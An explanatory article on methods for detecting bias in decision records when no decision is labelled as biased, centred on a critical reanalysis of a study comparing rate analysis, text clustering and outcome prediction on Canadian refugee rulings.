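# Comparing methods for detecting bias when no decision is labelled as biased

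## Why biased decisions carry no labels, and what can be tested instead

Courts, banks, employers, police forces and welfare offices make thousands of decisions about people. For decades statisticians, economists, lawyers and, more recently, computer scientists have searched the records of those decisions for signs that some groups get worse treatment than others. Some of their procedures only compare two percentages, while others train a machine-learning model on the full text of tens of thousands of rulings. A detection method is any procedure that takes decision records and reports whether, where or how strongly treatment differs between groups. The decisions can come from a person or from software.

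Researchers usually judge a detection method by running it on cases with known answers. For example, a laboratory tries a new blood test on people known to have the disease and people known not to, and counts the correct detections and false alarms. A reliable record of the right answers is called ground truth. For bias, the ground truth would be a record of which decisions or decision-makers were biased, and practically no dataset contains one.

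### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a measurable difference in decisions or outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. The groups may be defined by a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as ethnicity or gender, on which the law forbids basing unequal treatment) or by which judge heard their cases. Bias is a disparity, or a double standard behind one, that no legitimate factor justifies. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025), which compares three detection methods on Canadian refugee decisions, similarly treats a disparity as unfair only when legitimate, legally relevant factors cannot account for it.

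An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Judge Ames and Judge Burke each decide 200 refugee claims, some strong and some weak. Ames grants 20% of them and Burke grants 40%. At least two quite different explanations fit these totals.

| | Judge Ames grants | Judge Burke grants |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of cases: strong claims | 25 of 50 | 75 of 150 |
| Different mix of cases: weak claims | 15 of 150 | 5 of 50 |
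| Double standard: strong claims | 35 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Double standard: weak claims | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Total in either story | 40 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

If the mix of cases differs, both judges grant half of the strong claims and a tenth of the weak ones, and Burke's rate is higher only because Burke happened to hear more strong claims. Under the double standard, the two judges hear the same mix, and Ames is harsher on both strong and weak claims. Someone who sees only the overall grant rates of 20% and 40% cannot tell which explanation is true. The innocent explanation is plausible. Barale and colleagues, following the legal scholar Rehaag, point out that judges' grant rates may differ because of case types, claimant profiles or specialisation.

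Comparing grant rates can also miss a real difference in standards. If Burke still hears the stronger claims but both judges grant exactly 30%, claimants need a better case in front of Burke than in front of Ames.

Lawyers handle this gap with two questions. According to *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, a European court assessing an algorithm accused of indirect discrimination would ask first whether a significant disparity exists, and then whether it is justified. Counting can settle the first question, but the second depends partly on facts that nobody recorded and partly on a judgment about what ought to matter.

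### Three kinds of missing label

The most ordinary gap in a dataset is missing group membership. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits have incomplete demographic data, because they never collected it, because people declined to give it or because the records are inconsistent. In some settings, more data is missing for one group than for another, which can distort the comparison the auditor wants to make. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that existing surveys of the field mostly cover methods that assume complete demographic information. An institution could ask people which group they belong to, and researchers can sometimes infer it from other data, with some error.

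The correct outcome of each case is harder to obtain. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, so it has no data showing whether rejecting an applicant was a mistake. Computer scientists call this problem selective labels, because the decision being studied determines which outcomes can be observed.

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines an instance of this in 2,676 patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. For 1,650 of them (61.7%), the hospital withdrew life-sustaining treatment and they died, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. The researchers tried ten plausible ways of handling the missing outcomes. The ten resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, so accuracy on those patients could not show which model to trust for the rest. Yet for 19.6% of the test patients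 with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%.

Many human decisions lack even the partial record of outcomes that a bank has. If a country grants a refugee claim and the claimant stays, the persecution they feared cannot happen. If the country refuses the claim, it closes the file before any persecution could occur. In both cases, the archive contains the ruling but no independent evidence of whether it was correct.

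Even an archive without these gaps, with every person's group and every true outcome on file, would not show which decisions were biased. Calling a decision biased against someone means claiming that it would have gone differently if that person had belonged to another group but been the same in every respect that legitimately matters. An archive can't record that alternative decision because it never took place. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) explains the problem using earnings. The effect of discrimination on a Black worker is the difference between what the worker earns, Y_b, and what the same worker would have earned if white, Y_w, but researchers can observe only Y_b. The book also uses the example of Dr. Seuss's Sneetches, who enjoy privileges if they have stars on their bellies. A machine can add or remove the stars, so an observer can see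 how the same Sneetch is treated with and without them, but no machine can change a person's race.

Experiments partly avoid this problem by comparing averages. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes how the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of fictitious résumés, identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. This is strong evidence of bias among employers as a group, but it does not show that any single refusal was biased, since that employer might have ignored the résumé under either name. It also does not show which decisions about real applicants were biased.

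People also disagree about what "identical except for race" means. In another experiment in *Testing discrimination in practice*, Black and white testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. The researchers scripted the testers' behaviour and matched their clothes, but did not try to remove differences in accent. That choice is defensible if accent is part of what race is, but then clothes and manner might be part of it too, and holding them fixed may remove some of the discrimination that the experiment was meant to measure. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the whole model in which race is a treatment applied to otherwise identical units. If that objection holds, researchers not only cannot observe the entries in the missing column but also do not agree on what an entry would mean.

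Both difficulties appear in legal definitions of discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another "would be treated in a comparable situation". This is again a comparison with something that may never have happened. Indirect discrimination is a neutral-looking rule that puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. So somebody has to decide which aims and which differences are legitimate. In a comparison of men's and women's pay, performance reviews may be a legitimate reason for the gap or may themselves be biased. Two careful auditors can disagree about which, and this is a common reason why their methods give different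 results.

There are exceptions. An official may write down a discriminatory rule, or a researcher may deliberately add bias to a dataset, but ordinary decision records contain no such evidence.

### What two common formulas require

Many detection methods use a formula for equal treatment, and the missing labels limit which formulas an auditor can use. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the standard versions of two such formulas. Let A be a person's group (0 or 1), Ŷ the decision (1 if favourable) and Y the true outcome (1 if positive, for instance if the borrower would repay). The vertical bar means "given that".

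Demographic parity is the condition that every group receives a given decision at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity is the condition that, among people whose true outcome is positive, the decision-maker recognises every group at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In the example of the two judges, the claimants before each judge form a group, and a strong claim counts as a positive true outcome. The demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points in both stories. The equal opportunity gap is zero if the mix of cases differs (50% against 50%) and 30 points if there is a double standard (35% against 65%). Equal opportunity therefore distinguishes the two stories, but only if we know which claims were truly strong.

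An auditor can test demographic parity with only the decisions and each person's group. Wachter and colleagues note that it matches some of the tests that European courts use for indirect discrimination. Its weakness is that it ignores merit. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting the same percentage of each group but choosing qualified people from one and unqualified people from the other. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would also fail the test wherever repayment rates differ between the groups.

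Equal opportunity can't be tested using only the people who were accepted, even though their outcomes are visible. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the gap measured this way is always zero. Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates, and among accepted people the acceptance rate is 100% in every group. A lender would therefore pass however much it discriminated, provided it accepted at least one good borrower from each group.

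Another shortcut is to let a model guess the outcomes of the rejected. Valdrighi and colleagues also worked out what the guesses do to the result. For a simpler measure, the difference between two groups in the share of people who would repay, they found that

apparent gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the model's average error on those rejected people. Suppose the lender rejects 60% of one group and 30% of the other, and the model is too optimistic by 10 points about the rejected in both. The groups then appear to differ by 3 points more than they do (6 minus 3), even though the model errs equally for each. Rejection rates and errors distort equal opportunity as well, through a messier formula. The errors concern exactly the people whose outcomes nobody saw, so the researchers estimate them from accepted people, reweighted to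 resemble the rejected. For that they assume that, once the recorded features and the group are fixed, the decision has no further connection with the true outcome. The assumption is easier to grant for a lending algorithm than for a judge who has watched a claimant testify.

The last resort is to treat past decisions as the truth. Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that copies its target labels without error always satisfies it. Equal opportunity has this property, as do 13 of the 20 measures they examined from a 2018 review. If Ames's own rulings are the record of who deserved protection, Ames recognises 100% of deserving claimants. Burke also reaches 100% when judged by Burke's own rulings, so the 30-point gap disappears. Barale and colleagues, who computed group figures of this sort for models trained to predict refugee rulings, accept that the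 figures are hard to interpret without ground truth on whether the rulings were correct or justifiable.

Even perfect outcome data would not reveal which decisions were biased. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two scenarios, which can be pictured as two lenders. Let the group A be +1 or −1, with half the population in each, and let Y be +1 for people who repay and −1 for those who default. The first lender's score is a measure of financial conduct, equal to Y plus random noise, with A added. The second lender scores applicants on wealth alone, and in its population the chance of repaying depends only on wealth. Most people would say that only the first lender profiles by group.

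Within group a, the first lender's scores form two bell curves, one centred on a + 1 for people who repay and one on a − 1 for people who default, each weighted by how common such people are in the group. (With the numbers in the proof, about 88% of one group repay and about 12% of the other.) Wealth in the second lender's population could have the same distribution. If it does, and the chance of repaying rises with wealth at the right rate, the two lenders produce identical statistics for group, outcome and score. Every test built from those three quantities must then give the same result for both lenders. Access to the underlying features helps little unless the auditor adds assumptions from outside the data about what the features mean and what causes what.

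### Detecting bias, removing it, and testing the detectors

Much technical work on fairness is about removing bias, which is a separate task from detecting it. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) treated the two separately in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They proposed a test for disparate impact (the American legal term for widely different outcomes from a process that looks neutral), based on how well one can predict people's group from their other attributes. They then offered ways of altering the data to remove it. Anyone can check whether removal has shrunk the chosen gap, but detection has to come first, to establish whether the gap was bias to begin with. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, insists on that order and adds that the standard measures cannot distinguish unjustifiable bias from disparities that legitimate,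 task-relevant features explain.

Without labels, researchers can't measure how often a detection method is right, but they can check whether it behaves as a working method should. Barale and colleagues set out to check whether their methods confirm known disparities, whether they detect patterns that nobody had observed before, and whether one method's results corroborate another's.

- **Recovering known patterns.** A known pattern is a disparity established by evidence independent of the method under test, and a method that recovers it is probably sensitive enough to notice differences of that kind and size.
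- **Finding unknown patterns.** If a method reports a disparity that nobody had named, and separate evidence then bears it out, the method can probably tell people something they did not already know.
- **Corroboration between methods.** When one method's finding receives support from another's, the finding is less likely to be a quirk of a single procedure, provided that the two methods do not share the same quirks.

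## Three methods compared on 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions

In June 2025, Barale and colleagues published a comparison of three common ways of analysing decisions, applying each to the same Canadian refugee cases. The first calculates grant rates by judge, year, city and type of claimant. The second groups decisions by the similarity of their wording, and the third trains software to predict the outcome. Nobody knows which decisions were biased, so the researchers compared the methods "to one another rather than to a ground truth". The methods often disagreed, and the researchers concluded that none of them can distinguish bias from the discretion that refugee law leaves to judges. That conclusion is probably right, but the disagreement is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because several of the study's figures don't measure what they seem to.

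### The AsyLex archive

*AsyLex* (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the archive of 59,112 documents, each containing a full written decision. The team downloaded the documents, dated from 1996 to 2022, from the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), an online library of legal decisions. To get data they could count, they trained a language model to extract details such as the claimant's gender, the evidence offered and the legal ground of the claim. They found other details, including judges' names, by searching for fixed patterns.

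In the 2025 comparison, 27.1% of the decisions are grants and 72.9% are refusals. The researchers report that 92.19% of the decisions are appeals. People mostly appeal after losing, so 27.1% is not the rate at which Canada accepts refugees. CanLII also lacks the decisions that the authorities withhold for privacy. AsyLex contains 2,009 documents from 2021, when people in Canada filed 48,014 new refugee claims and 10,055 appeals. Barale and colleagues accept that the sample may over-represent some judges, regions or groups of claimants, and present their findings as patterns within the dataset.

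Only 26,655 of the 59,112 documents are labelled as granted or refused. The AsyLex team checked the outcomes of 1,682 documents by hand. For the others, one model extracted sentences announcing the verdict, a second classified each sentence as a grant or a refusal, and each document received the label given to most of its extracted sentences. The second model correctly classified 99.3% of sentences with known answers, but the first found only about two thirds of the verdict passages that annotators had marked. Of the labelled documents, 7,020 (26.3%) are grants, which matches the average grant rate that the 2025 comparison uses in its analysis of claimants.

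Other details are also incomplete or unreliable. The software identified the hearing city in 28,127 documents. It found 43% of the mentions of legal grounds that annotators had marked, and it was wrong about 40% of the passages it flagged as legal grounds. Only 251 documents date from before 2001.

Some of the documents may not concern refugee claims. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2023) report in *Automated Refugee Case Analysis* that they searched CanLII for decisions of the Immigration and Refugee Board containing the word "refugee". The board's own name contains that word, so the search may have returned almost anything the board published. Their examples of tribunals in the data include the Immigration Appeal Division, which handles matters such as family sponsorship and deportation. According to the *AsyLex* paper, the second most common phrase that the software flagged as information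 about a claimant was "canadian citizen", with 4,508 occurrences. That phrase fits someone sponsoring a husband or wife much better than someone seeking asylum in Canada. The 92.19% figure for refugee appeals doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because it covers only 23,022 documents.

### How the three methods work

The first method, feature-based analysis, calculates the percentage of decisions with each extracted feature, such as a particular hearing city, that were grants. The results are easy to follow, but the analyst must choose the features in advance, so the method mostly confirms or refutes disparities that somebody already suspected.

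Clustering needs no such list. An embedding model from OpenAI turned the text of each decision into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A standard algorithm called K-means then divided the decisions into K groups. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns every decision to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its decisions and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

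Σₖ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for decision i, μₖ is the centre of cluster k, and the inner sum runs over the decisions in that cluster. The researchers report two clusters. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the clusters differed in outcome, judge, year and so on. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed.

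For the third method, the researchers trained two models to predict whether a judge would grant or refuse a claim. One is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about the extracted features, such as whether the hearing took place before a certain date. A useful question splits a mixed set of decisions into two more uniform ones. Gini impurity measures how mixed a set is. It equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of grants, so it is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 if all the outcomes are the same. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from the questions that use it, averaged over the trees. The other model is a small neural network trained on the full text of the decisions.

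The researchers also ran all three methods on a "controlled subset" of 592 decisions by six judges, to see how the methods behave when the data vary less. Three of these judges (numbers 146, 465 and 497) had refused every claim. The other three (280, 154 and 346) had above-average grant rates.

### Which method found which disparity

The study ends its results with a table of the disparities that each method revealed. The version below adds the main figures.

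| Disparity by | Grant rates by feature | Clusters of similar wording | Outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes: 37.6-point swing | No | Yes: hearing date is the top predictor |
| City | Yes | No | No |
| Claimant | Yes: women 20%, minors 16.4%, LGBTQIA+ claimants 12.2% | Country only | No: 5.6% of total importance |
| Judge | Yes: from 0 to 100% | Yes: clusters largely match judge groups | No |
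| Legal ground | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Grant rates moved by 37.6 percentage points over the 26-year period. The forest relied on the hearing date more than on any other feature, but the two clusters did not differ significantly in year. Policies, claimants' home countries and the mix of tribunals can change over that time, so the swing alone doesn't suggest bias. Some of it could also be noise, because few documents date from the early years.

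**City.** The feature analysis found gaps between hearing cities. Barale and colleagues thought institutional norms or scheduling might explain them, but considered the gaps large enough to deserve scrutiny. Hearing city ranked low in the forest and was unrelated to the clusters. More than half of the documents with a known location come from Toronto, while about 70 (0.25%) come from Halifax.

**Claimant.** Women, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants all had grant rates below the 26.3% average. That average covers all claimants, so comparing with it understates or overstates the gaps between women and men, minors and adults, or LGBTQIA+ and heterosexual claimants by an unknown amount. The clusters were unrelated to gender, age or sexual orientation but differed by country. For instance, Nigerian claimants leaned towards one cluster by 9% and Haitian claimants by 13%. The combined feature importance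 of all claimant characteristics was only 5.6%.

Judges' grant rates range from 0 to 100%, but that range is a little misleading. The busiest judges in the study's chart granted between 0 and 45% of claims, so the higher rates must come from judges with fewer decisions, whose percentages are less stable. The differences among busy judges are still large. Judge 99 refused all 161 claims in the chart, and judge 280 granted 84 of 199.

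Clustering also separated the claims into two groups with very different grant rates, 7.2% in one cluster and 40.6% in the other, which held 89.3% of all grants. In the subset of six judges, the judges who refused everything made 85.8% of the decisions in the first cluster, and the three more generous judges made 98.1% of those in the second.

The chart shows that the three generous judges made 380 decisions, 165 of them grants, and the other judges made 212. Combined with the percentages above, these counts imply that the first cluster holds about 239 decisions and the second about 353. At most 35 or so of the generous judges' 215 refusals can be in the first cluster, so at least 180 or so are in the second with the grants. In this subset, the clusters therefore match the judge, or the kind of case the judge hears, much more closely than they match the verdict.

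The two clusters may well contain different kinds of case. Barale and colleagues found that decisions in the low-grant cluster discuss credibility at length, while those in the other refer more often to family ties and vulnerability. They suggest that refusals sound alike because they tend to rest on a lack of credibility, whereas judges give more varied reasons for grants. But sponsorship and deportation appeals would also be likely to discuss family ties. If the archive includes many of those appeals, the gap between grant rates of 7.2% and 40.6% may partly reflect a difference in the legal questions being decided. Tabulating the clusters by tribunal would be a simple way to check this.

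**Legal ground.** The Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The study's table ticks all three methods for this feature, but the researchers' text calls the prediction result inconclusive. The other two methods showed differences, but the patterns conflicted. In the tabulated features, the judges who refused everything cited religion in 43.2% of cases and nationality in 37.1%. In the cluster dominated by those judges, however, social group or political opinion was more likely to be cited. Neither pattern deserves much confidence, because the software misses more than half of the mentions of legal grounds.

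### Choosing six judges by their outcomes

The researchers sorted the six judges into a low group and a high group by grant rate, then tested whether the groups' grant rates differed. They took the resulting p-value of 1.76 × 10⁻²⁷ as validation of their choice, but they had already selected the groups for that difference, so the test would have given a very small p-value for almost any archive with enough judges.

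Chance alone doesn't explain the differences between the judges. If every claim had a 27.1% chance of success, a judge with 77 cases, such as number 497, would refuse them all less than once in ten billion times. These judges differ in either their standards or their caseloads. The analysis was meant to find out which, but the p-value can't distinguish between the two.

It's also unclear why the researchers chose these six judges. They say they selected judges by the number of decisions and grouped them by outcome. Yet judge 99, who refused all 161 claims, is missing from the low group, and two of the three judges in that group do not appear in the chart of the busiest judges. The judges in the "high" group are generous only by comparison, having granted 42%, 44% and 45% of their cases.

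Several findings follow automatically from how the judges were selected. Barale and colleagues report that outcomes improved by 20% for minors and 54% for LGBTQIA+ claimants when high-grant judges heard their cases. The low-grant judges had granted no claims at all, so any group with at least one grant had to do better before the high-grant judges. If the figures are percentage points, they are the high-grant judges' grant rates for these claimants, and minors did worse than those judges' overall rate of 43%.

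The comparison of legal grounds has the same flaw. The researchers contrast a 0% grant rate when low-grant judges cite nationality with a 60% rate when high-grant judges cite political opinion. The low-grant judges would have a 0% grant rate on any ground. The two rates also differ in both judge and ground, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. The researchers describe the gap as 49.9%, but the rates they give differ by 60 percentage points.

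They also found that women, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants went disproportionately to the low-grant judges, and inferred that the board does not assign cases at random. That may be right, but selecting judges by outcome can produce the same pattern without anyone steering vulnerable people towards harsh judges. If some group's claims are weaker on paper, or of a kind that rarely succeeds on appeal, a judge who happens to specialise in them will have a low grant rate and is then more likely to enter the low group. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the clusters, which nearly reproduce the two groups of judges but showed no significant relation to gender, age or sexual orientation. Perhaps the 592 decisions included too few such claimants for the test to detect one.

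### What the prediction scores measure

The researchers trained the forest on different sets of features to see which set was most informative. The table gives two percentage scores for each set. The last row, calculated from the grant rates, gives the scores that refusing every claim would achieve.

| Features given to the forest | F1, all decisions | Accuracy, all decisions | F1, six judges | Accuracy, six judges |
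|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant, locations and evidence | 80.9 | 73.9 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Dates, city, tribunal, hearing type and judge | 80.7 | 73.4 | 87.4 | 79.0 |
| Locations only | 79.5 | 73.5 | 83.7 | 75.0 |
| Judge only | 61.6 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Claimant only | 76.7 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 72.4 |
| Legal grounds, credibility and other reasons | 82.1 | 74.1 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| All features | 89.8 | 79.1 | 93.8 | 77.0 |
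| None: refuse every claim | 42 | 72.9 | 42 | 72.1 |

With the full set of features, the forest predicts outcomes with 77.0% accuracy. Barale and colleagues write that accuracy can reach up to 93.8%, but that number is the same model's F1 score, in the bottom right of the forest's results. Refusing every claim would be right 72.1% of the time, so the model gains about five points. On the complete archive, no partial set of features beats always refusing by more than 1.2 points. Gains this small are weak evidence for ranking the features or for deciding which disparities the method detects.

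The F1 scores look much better, but they cannot come from the same predictions as the accuracies. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. F1 is calculated separately for grants and for refusals, and the researchers say that they report the plain average of the two (the macro F1). Call the number of correctly predicted grants a, the number of correctly predicted refusals b and the number of errors e. Then:

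F1 for grants = 2a / (2a + e)

F1 for refusals = 2b / (2b + e)

accuracy = (a + b) / (a + b + e)

With two possible outcomes, macro F1 can't be higher than accuracy, but in the forest's results it is higher in 13 of 14 rows, once by almost 17 points. The F1 score for each outcome is 2x / (2x + e), where x is the number of correct predictions of that outcome and e is the total number of errors. This function rises more slowly as x grows, so the average of its values at two points can't exceed its value at their midpoint. Macro F1 is the average of the two outcomes' scores, and the value at the midpoint equals the accuracy.

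Either the two columns describe different data or the F1 scores are not the averages described in the text. One possible cause is oversampling, in which researchers duplicate examples of the rarer outcome to give it more weight in training. If copies of one decision end up in both the training data and the validation data, the model can score well on validation because it has already been trained on that decision. The researchers did oversample, but they say they duplicated refusals because these were the minority, even though refusals make up 72.9% of the archive. Whatever the explanation, the accuracies on test data are safer to rely on, and they are unimpressive.

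#### How much the judge matters

The researchers give conflicting answers on whether the judge's identity predicts outcomes. In one passage they write that it does not strongly predict them, which is consistent with their summary table. In another, they list the judge's identity and the hearing date among the signals that rank above the written legal reasons. Both statements are based on the forest model, but the first refers to a version given only the judge and the second to feature importance in the full model.

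The subset of six judges shows how little the first kind of result can tell us. Even the most generous of the six refused 55% of the cases, so the best guess about any single claim is a refusal, whoever hears it. Knowing the judge can't improve accuracy here, although some judges granted 0% and others more than 40%. (A large gap in rates can likewise coexist with a low feature importance.)

A different score, the ROC AUC, does reflect the gap. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen grant higher than a randomly chosen refusal, with 50% for pure guessing. The judge-only model scores 75.0% on the subset, and the selection of judges alone predicts nearly that number. Every grant came from a high-grant judge, while 212 of the 427 refusals (49.6%) came from low-grant judges, and the model can rank any grant above those refusals. For the remaining refusals, both cases come from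 high-grant judges. If the model treats those judges alike, it ranks the two cases correctly half the time, which adds 25.2 points for a total of 74.8%. On the complete archive, where nobody had picked the judges, the score is 67.6%, which suggests that the judge's name does carry some information about the outcome.

#### A network that may have read the verdict

The neural network did far better than the forest, with 94.9% accuracy and an AUC of 99.9%. But it used the full text of each decision, which normally includes the outcome. The *AsyLex* paper prints a sample ending in which the verdict appears just above the judge's name and the date. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AsyLex* lists a separate file of extracted sentences that should all state the outcome directly. Most of the archive's outcome labels came from such sentences. Barale and colleagues describe no step that removes these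 sentences before training. If they stayed in, the network could learn to find the verdict instead of predicting it, and its high score would not show which facts influence judges.

Deleting the last paragraph might not be enough. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), a study of French custody rulings, describes the same danger at France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. Its judges introduce the appellant's argument with one set phrase if they are going to reject the appeal and a slightly different one if they are going to allow it. Earlier researchers reported accuracies of 97% and more for that court, and Zambrano suspects their models had learned the phrases.

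The forest also has this problem, to a lesser degree. Some of its features, such as remarks about credibility and state protection, come from the judge's explanation of the ruling, which is worded to support a conclusion the judge has already reached. Even the claimant's details come from the judge's account of the case, which may leave out whatever the judge thought unimportant.

#### Equal opportunity without correct answers

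Barale and colleagues chose equal opportunity as their fairness measure because it fits legal principles and focuses on favourable outcomes. They compared the models' recall between groups. Recall is the share of claims granted by judges that the model also predicts as grants.

The forest's recall was 80.8% for women, 86.1% for men, 88.7% for cases involving minors and 93.9% for LGBTQIA+ claimants. The largest gap, between women and LGBTQIA+ claimants, is 13.1 points. Recall is measured here against past decisions, as if they were the truth, so it leaves out any deserving woman whom a judge wrongly refused. The gap between men and women therefore isn't enough to show that women are worse off.

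LGBTQIA+ claimants had the lowest grant rate of any group in the study, 12.2%, and the forest had its highest recall on their cases. The model was good at identifying the few grants they received, but recall does not measure whether they should have received more.

The two models' results also differ on which group is at a disadvantage. The neural network's recall was 99.8% for women and 97.8% for men, which reverses the direction of the gap. The judges' decisions were the same in both tests, and only the model and the information it received changed. At least part of the recall gap therefore reflects how well each model copies decisions about men and women.

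### Reasons as well as outcomes

Barale and colleagues conclude from their results that legal fairness has several parts. Similar cases should get similar outcomes, but judges should also follow a consistent process and give legally acceptable reasons. How common an outcome is therefore doesn't show whether the decision was fair, because the reasoning behind it may be good or bad.

Bias is especially hard to identify in refugee decisions. Race and religion are supposed to have no influence on hiring or lending, but they may be the reason a refugee claimant needs protection. A judge who ignored a claimant's religion could be failing to apply the law, and equal grant rates across religions would be suspicious if members of some religions face much worse persecution. Judges must also decide whether they believe a claimant, and conscientious judges can disagree about that.

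The researchers argue that each method relies on an assumption about fairness that isn't part of the law. Comparing rates assumes that cases with the same recorded features should end the same way, although their merits may differ in unrecorded ways. Clustering treats decisions with similar wording as legally similar, but a single sentence near the end may decide the case. Prediction treats a predictable decision as a consistent application of legal rules, even though the model may have learned from the hearing date.

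The researchers also object that all three methods find correlations but cannot establish causes. It is especially hard to estimate from text how the same claimant would have fared before another judge, because documents don't mark which words describe the claimant's situation and which express the judge's reaction to it. For future datasets, they recommend annotating the justifications in each decision, so that methods can examine the reasons as well as the result.

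This argument would hold even if the three methods had agreed perfectly. If all three had found that a certain judge refuses more claims, lawful discretion could still explain the difference. So the study's main conclusion does not depend on its doubtful scores. The claim that the methods are unreliable because they contradict one another is less well supported. Some of the contradictions come from poor extraction software, an unusual selection of judges and models that barely improve on a constant guess. A better-run comparison might find more agreement, but that would not help show whether the decisions were fair.

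Annotated reasons could also miss some bias. A judge might demand stronger evidence from one nationality than from another, yet give a careful, legally acceptable explanation in each refusal of why the evidence fell short. The double standard would show only when someone compared the evidence in those refusals with the evidence in grants to other claimants. Reasons can reveal that a judge relied on something irrelevant, but judges write them to defend a decision, so an auditor needs both the reasons and the pattern of outcomes.

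### How later work has read the study

A month after the study appeared, Zambrano cited it as compelling evidence that a judge's identity affects outcomes, but drew stronger conclusions than the study did. Zambrano calls F1 "a measure of accuracy" and takes its rise from 89.8% on the complete archive to 93.8% on the six judges as proof that the forest had learned the judges' habits. However, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.0%. Zambrano also concludes from the 20% and 54% improvements that outcomes depend less on a claim's merits than on which judge happens to hear it. Barale and colleagues had warned against that kind of inference because different judges may receive different cases.

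In a separate experiment, Zambrano tested for a judge effect more directly than a forest with a column of judge numbers does. The experiment used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Zambrano trained one model for each of 13 judges, using only that judge's past rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. All the models received facts such as each parent's request and the child's stated preference. If judges were interchangeable, the general model should perform at least as well as the single-judge models, because it was trained on far more rulings.

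With random forests, the specialist model outperformed the general model for all 13 judges. With each of two other algorithms, it did so for 9 of the 13. The margin could be wide, as for one judge in Besançon, where the specialist's F1 was 80.7% and the general model's was 65.8%. These results suggest that judges weigh the same recorded facts differently, though the test sets are small (62 to 165 rulings per judge).

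The specialist models may also have had an unfair advantage. The 18,937 rulings come from only 10,306 cases, because each child in a family counts as a separate ruling. Zambrano set aside 20% of each judge's rulings for testing. Unless the split kept siblings together, a specialist could be trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, usually with the same parents, nearly the same facts and the same result. The general model was trained on other judges' cases, so it would not have had this advantage.

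## Checking whether a method recovers disparities already established

When methods give different results, as they did on the Canadian refugee decisions, the difference alone can't show which of them is wrong. It helps to test whether a method finds a disparity that somebody has already established by other means. Psychologists have checked questionnaires this way for decades, a check they call known-groups validity. StrokEngine's *Known groups method* gives the example of a depression scale, on which people without depression should score lower than people with it.

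Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out the logic of this check for traits that nobody can observe directly. Their example is Thurstone and Chave's scale of attitudes toward the church, on which churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. If they hadn't, it would be hard to believe that the scale measured those attitudes. They add that a scale that separated the two groups completely would probably be measuring attendance, because some people attend without enthusiasm and some believers stay at home.

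A researcher can check a bias detection method by running it without the evidence that established a known disparity, then comparing its results with that disparity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), on software that processes language, suggests a variant in which the researcher checks whether a bias measure gives a higher score to a model designed to be more biased.

Recovering an established disparity shows that a method is sensitive to disparities of that kind and size, but a failure to recover one is harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations that also apply here. The method may be insensitive, the disparity may not exist (at least in these records), or the check may be a poor one. In the refugee archive, for example, a method could miss a real difference between legal grounds because the extraction software had overlooked more than half of the mentions.

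### How much a hit is worth

Suppose a method reports a pattern. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly that report, the hit, supports the pattern:

likelihood ratio = Pr(hit | pattern real) / Pr(hit | pattern not real)

Multiplying the odds that the pattern is real by this ratio gives the new odds. If the odds were even and the method reports 90% of real patterns and 10% of unreal ones, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises from 50% to 90%. If the method instead reports 80% of unreal patterns, the ratio is only 1.125 and the probability rises to 53%. A method that reports bias everywhere would recover every known pattern, but its ratio would be 1, so its reports would not change the probability.

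Known patterns provide information only about the numerator of the fraction, and usually not much. Suppose a method recovers all four of four known patterns. If its true detection rate is p and the four checks are independent, the chance of this result is p⁴, which equals 0.05 when p = 0.47. A method that detects only 47% of real disparities would therefore get a perfect score one time in twenty, so 47% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate. Raising the bound to 80% would take 14 known patterns, all recovered, and raising it to 90% would take 29.

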